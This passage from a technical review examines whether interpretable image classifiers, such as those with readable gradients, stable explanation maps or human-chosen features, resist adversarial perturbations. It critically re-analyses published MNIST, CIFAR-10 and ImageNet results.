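At ε = 0.2, the readable maps raised accuracy by 58 points over ordinary training, but unreadable shuffled maps raised it by 45. Most of the gain therefore came from shrinking the gradient. The readable direction added another 6 to 13 points, depending on the control used for comparison.

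That smaller effect seems to be real. Noack and colleagues also shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each map. As they shuffled more, accuracy at ε = 0.2 fell even though the gradients became smaller. If only size mattered, accuracy should have risen. They argue that a network has to be sensitive to something to tell a 4 from a 9, and that when its gradient is readable, that limited sensitivity is concentrated on features that are hard to disturb.

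The useful maps came from a network trained on attacked digits, so they may have carried information about which pixels are safe to rely on. Shuffling destroys that information along with the readability, so the experiment doesn't show that readability made the direction useful. SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network did barely better than shuffled ones.

Noack and colleagues reply that their method does more than copy a robust network. At ε = 0.25, the new network scored 41.2%, compared with 32.1% for the robust network that supplied its maps, and SmoothGrad maps worked better than that network's raw gradients. But because SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of a digit, its maps also record how the score changes around that digit. This information is useful for robustness whether or not it makes the maps easier to read.

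The accuracies are probably too high. The ordinary network was still 79% accurate at ε = 0.1, while the two ordinary networks that Boopathy and colleagues attacked failed on nearly every digit. Noack and colleagues also averaged accuracy over three restarts instead of counting a digit as misclassified if any restart succeeded, and they used no gradient-free attack. Their method scored 11.5% at ε = 0.3, about the same as answering "1" every time, though they describe it as the most robust at that ε.

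On CIFAR-10, direction mattered more. At 8/255, networks trained on maps from an adversarially trained network scored 14.3%, compared with 1.9% for shuffled maps and 1.8% for maps from an ordinary network. Adversarial training gave 25.4%.

### Gradients that point towards another class

Ganz and colleagues used no adversarially trained networks. They trained classifiers of colour images so that the gradient of each class score pointed from the input image towards a representative of that class. Depending on the version, the representative was a single training image, the class average, or the class member nearest to the input. They also tried gradients from a diffusion model. None of the classifiers were trained on perturbed images, although a diffusion model learns from noisy ones.

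They report that these networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and comparable to adversarially trained ones. Networks with better-aligned gradients tended to be more robust. Adding the same penalty to adversarial training improved robustness further, by up to 5.25%. This is better evidence for the strong claim than Noack and colleagues' result, because the targets did not come from a robust network.

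But the targets have robustness built into them in another way. Suppose a network met the goal exactly, with the same scale c for every class:

∇f_c(x) ∝ r_c − x, so with a common scale, f_c(x) = −½ ‖x − r_c‖² + constant

If the constants are equal too, a network that followed the objective perfectly would be a nearest-prototype classifier, giving the highest score to the class whose representative is closest to the image. With the nearest-neighbour targets, it would compare the image with stored examples instead. Both designs resist small L2 changes on MNIST for geometric reasons that don't depend on anyone inspecting their gradients. The actual penalty fixes only the direction of each gradient, so it pushes real networks towards these designs, but they may not fully become either one.

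A readable gradient also does not determine how far an image lies from the decision boundary. For example, a classifier might look at a single pixel whose value is 0.8 in every image of class A and 0.2 in every image of class B. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 both classify every clean image correctly, and the gradient of the score is the same for both. But changing the pixel by 0.1 never fools the classifier with the 0.5 threshold, while lowering it by 0.1 makes the other misclassify every class A image. The distance depends on how far the correct class's score is ahead and on the size of the gradient, and a gradient image rescaled for display shows neither.

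For input gradients, the evidence supports a limited version of the claim that interpretability predicts robustness. Training a network so that its gradients point in certain recognisable directions makes it harder to fool, but so does making the gradients smaller, and the directions that help are ones already found in robust networks or prototypes.

### Explanations that stay the same under attack

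Boopathy and colleagues required their explanations to stay the same when an attacker changed the image, but not to be recognisable. The explanations were class activation maps, which give each region of an image a share of a class score. The shares add up to the score, apart from a scaling factor.

This property leads to a simple theorem. Write I(x, k) for the map of class k and f_k(x) for its score. If an attack changes the label from y to k, the two maps must change by at least

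½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, k) − I(x′, k)‖₁ ) ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_k(x) )

Suppose the right label has a score of 9 and the wrong one a score of 1. To change the label, an attack must close the gap of 8 by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both. Each score is the sum of its map, so the two maps must change by at least 8 in total, or 4 after the factor of ½. If no attack within the budget can change the maps by that much, the network can't be fooled into choosing that wrong label.

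The theorem is correct, but it implies that this measure of interpretability is nearly the same as robustness. Keeping the maps stable also keeps the scores stable, which is the purpose of a defence. On the paper's three-layer digit network, the median change in the maps was only about a fifth larger than the minimum the theorem allows.

The measure also does not depend on whether anyone can understand the maps. Rearranging the regions of every map in the same random order would make the maps unreadable to people but leave the distances in the formula unchanged.

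Training penalised the largest change in the maps that a 40-step search could find within ε = 0.3. The method therefore used perturbed digits, as adversarial training does, but computed the classification loss only on clean ones. The penalty covered the maps of all the wrong labels, weighted by their probabilities, because a defender doesn't know which wrong label an attacker will choose.

The table compares this method with four others on the paper's two MNIST networks. Accuracies are percentages under 200-step PGD. The last column gives the rank correlation between the correct label's map before and after a separate attack, which tries to change that map without changing the prediction. A value of 1 means the attack left the order of the regions unchanged.

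| Training | Pooling network: clean | Pooling network: ε = 0.2 | Three-layer network: clean | Three-layer network: ε = 0.3 | Three-layer network: map correlation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Adversarial | 93.0 | 69.5 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 0.86 |
| Stable maps, all labels | 95.0 | 68.0 | 95.0 | 79.0 | 0.91 |
| Stable map, right label only | 97.5 | 20.0 | 97.5 | 12.5 | 0.69 |
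| Stable integrated gradients | 98.0 | 5.0 | 98.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

On the pooling network at ε = 0.2, stable maps did about as well as adversarial training. The two differed by 1.5 points, which is only three of the 200 test digits. On the three-layer network at ε = 0.3, adversarial training did ten points better.

The two bottom rows show that robustness depends heavily on which explanation the training stabilises. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the digit, also add up to the score, but the earlier method that stabilised them reached only 5% at ε = 0.2. Stabilising only the right label's map did little better, probably because an attacker can then raise a wrong label's score without changing that map.

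The last column gives a rough test of whether stable explanations predict robustness. Stability separates the ordinary network from the adversarially trained one, but otherwise the relationship is loose. The network with the most stable maps is less robust than the adversarially trained one, and a network with a fairly high correlation of 0.69 has an accuracy of 12.5%.

The attacks pass some of the checks for masking. Accuracy fell as the budget grew, and for the network with stable maps it fell from 91% after ten PGD steps to 79% after 100 and was still 79% after 200. Long attacks were necessary because the integrated-gradients network kept 90.5% accuracy after ten steps, which were probably too few to use the whole budget, but only 0.5% after 100. Boopathy and colleagues did not report a gradient-free attack on MNIST.

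One variant, which combined stable maps with a loss on attacked digits, did much better than adversarial training above the training budget. It kept 62% accuracy at ε = 0.4, where the adversarially trained network had dropped to zero. This could be a real advantage, but the result needs to be checked with a gradient-free attack, since the previous networks that did well at such large budgets did so partly because the attacks were weak.

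Boopathy and colleagues also looked at what the hidden units of their colour-image networks responded to. Starting from several images, they changed the pixels to activate one unit as strongly as possible. Stable-map training and adversarial training produced similar recognisable textures, while ordinary training and training for stable integrated gradients did not. So a network trained to have stable explanations can also develop recognisable features, but the evidence is only a few example pictures.

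### Letting people choose the features

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, came closest to testing interpretability as people usually understand it. They had a person decide which hidden features were meaningful, before any attack. Their method trains a small convolutional network one layer at a time:

1. Train the network to classify digits, with a penalty that keeps the layer's activity sparse.
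2. Show a person where each channel of the layer responds on a set of sample digits.
3. Freeze the channels that the person finds meaningful.
4. Retrain the others, with an extra penalty if they duplicate the frozen ones.
5. Repeat until the person has accepted every channel or finds no more to accept, then move to the next layer.

The first layer of the MNIST network learned to detect lines at different angles. The second learned to detect larger parts, such as the corner at the bottom of a 2. To label an image "2", the network combined this corner with a horizontal line at the bottom and a tilted line in the middle, much as a person might describe the digit.

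Pan and Zhang compared this network with an ordinary network with the same structure and with one that had only the sparsity penalty. All three had 98.4% clean accuracy on MNIST, so this comparison is fairer than most. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Ordinary | Sparse | Features chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 71.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 26.5 | 35.5 | 39.2 |
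| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ε = 0.1 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ε = 0.2 | 65.8 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

The network with the chosen features did best in every row, but sparsity accounts for most of the gain. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, the sparsity penalty added 6.5 points of accuracy and the rest of the method added 1.4. At ε = 0.2, they added 9.0 and 3.7 points. At ε = 0.3, all three networks did worse than guessing.

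Even those few points may not come from the person's choices. The full method also trained in stages, froze channels and penalised duplicates, whereas the sparse network was trained without these steps. A useful control would be to run the same procedure but accept channels at random. Training each kind of network several times would also help, since a difference of 1.4 points could easily come from the random starting weights.

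The method did better on a simpler dataset of 1s, 4s and 7s, which Pan and Zhang coloured red, green or blue. The networks had to identify both the digit and its colour. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, accuracy was 8.8% for the ordinary network, 19.0% for the sparse one and 32.1% for the one with chosen features, so here the rest of the method added more than sparsity did. But by ε = 0.2 all three were below 4%, so the advantage held over only a narrow range of perturbation budgets.

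Pan and Zhang argue that robustness is a by-product of interpretability, because people recognise strokes by their direction and position, which slight changes to a few pixels can hardly alter. The weak point in this argument is the network's stroke detector. A person may agree that a channel responds to horizontal lines on clean digits, but the channel is still a weighted sum of pixels, which an attacker can lower without removing the line. Judging the feature on ordinary images therefore does not show how it behaves on images an attacker has altered.

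### Weights that look like digits

Pictures of a network's weights are easy to inspect but predict robustness poorly. SoftHebb was more robust than K-means, although both store averages of similar digits. The Krotov-Hopfield network that Inoue and colleagues trained stored whole digits but did badly under PGD. Matrix GLVQ is easy to fool because of how it measures distance, which pictures of its prototypes don't show. For dense associative memory, nobody has reported how large a change fools the version with digit-like memories.

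Robust networks can also have weights that don't look like anything recognizable. The thresholding filters in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network are single dots when drawn as pictures, and a person who saw them would have no reason to guess that the network is robust.

Clearer pictures of a network's weights don't necessarily mean it has learned better. *Delving into Unsupervised Hebbian Learning from Artificial Intelligence Perspectives* (2025) trained 784 hidden units on Fashion-MNIST with the Krotov-Hopfield rule and drew their weights after different numbers of passes through the data. With the rule's anti-Hebbian step, which pushes a lower-ranked unit away from the image, accuracy was highest after 20 passes, when the weights showed only rough outlines of clothes.

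Without the anti-Hebbian step, test accuracy peaked after 50 passes, when the weights matched the images well, but training accuracy peaked after ten passes, before the weights matched. These results concern clean accuracy on images of clothes, not attacks on digits, but they suggest that the look of the weights is an unreliable guide to when a Hebbian layer has learned well.

Superposition also makes interpretability harder to judge, because a picture of one unit's weights may look like noise even when the layer as a whole represents sensible features. Comparing these pictures across networks would then partly measure how the features are distributed among the units.

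### Do networks that see more like people resist better?

Another approach is to compare many existing networks without retraining them. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 classifiers of ImageNet photographs, and a later version by Hoak and colleagues extended the comparison to 144. They took scores from Brain-Score, a library that measures how closely a network resembles human and animal vision, and attacked every network with AutoAttack.

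The later version used 105 benchmarks of three kinds. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activity with recordings from the visual system. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, including whether it makes the same mistakes. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, often on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered photographs. The table shows the percentage of the variation in robust accuracy that each kind's average score explains.

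| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

None of these averages is a useful predictor, and they get worse as the budget grows, although even the largest budget is only an eighth of the usual 8/255. The engineering score has slight success at the lowest budget because it includes ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and robust accuracy under a very weak attack partly reflects how accurate the network is without one.

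Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At the largest attack budget, the best neural benchmark compared networks with recordings from V2, an early visual area, made while the subjects viewed natural textures. Two sets of engineering benchmarks also kept a positive relationship with robustness. They use images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, and give credit for naming the shape. Networks that could still recognise objects whose shapes had been broken up, which people find hard, tended to be less robust.

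Other kinds of resemblance to people didn't predict greater robustness. Many behavioural benchmarks were negatively related to robustness at the two larger budgets, and the neural benchmarks with the most negative relationships were typically those based on brain scans.

Hoak and colleagues call the best benchmarks strong predictors, which seems overstated. Their chart of correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4. If the largest are about 0.4, the best single benchmark explains roughly a sixth of the variation in the networks' ranks. With 105 benchmarks, about five would pass the usual 5% significance test at each budget by chance.

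The two versions of the study also differ in the details. With 118 networks, the average scores explained up to 13%, 7% and 27% of the variation, more than with 144. In the earlier version, neural benchmarks had the more stable relationship with robustness and engineering benchmarks varied widely, while the later version found the reverse. The shape benchmarks and the V2 texture benchmark stood out in both versions, so those results are more believable.

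Hoak and colleagues plotted 144 networks by their benchmark scores and found that the most robust ones formed a tight cluster. They take this as a sign that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness. But some of the networks were adversarially trained, which may explain both their robustness and their similar scores. Repeating the analysis without those networks would show whether the benchmarks predict robustness in the rest.

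Hoak and colleagues handled masking well. They excluded all seven VOne networks, which imitate the first stage of the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on their altered or masked gradients. Earlier work had reported that these networks were more robust than ordinary ones, but some of that advantage may have come from failed attacks.

The benchmarks also don't measure interpretability, since a network can respond to textures as a monkey's visual system does even if no one can say what its units represent. The preference for shape is closer to what people mean by a sensible feature, but MNIST digits have hardly any texture, so it's unclear whether a similar finding would hold for them.

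### Perturbations that people recognise

Recognisable perturbations are the most persuasive pictures in this literature, but they cannot serve as a measure of interpretability fixed before the attack, because an attack produces them. Ganz and colleagues judged whether a network had recognisable gradients by running a large attack towards a chosen class and looking at the result. They note that there is no agreed numerical measure of this property.

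How meaningful an attack's change to an image looks also depends on the size of the change. If researchers show the smallest change that fools each network, the change for a robust network is larger almost by definition, and it may look more meaningful just because a larger change can form a more recognizable shape.

Using the same budget for every network removes this problem, and adversarially trained networks still produce more recognisable images than ordinary ones. That comparison distinguishes the two groups but doesn't rank the networks within each group by robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) used adversarial training with only a small perturbation budget. The resulting networks had recognisable gradients and about the same clean accuracy as ordinary networks, but weren't highly robust.

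This is the clearest counterexample to the strong claim, since training against even small perturbations made the pictures look right. A better test on digits would use the same perturbation budget for every network and ask people which digit each perturbation resembles, without telling them which network produced the image. Researchers could then compare the answers with robust accuracy under a different attack, preferably one that doesn't use gradients.
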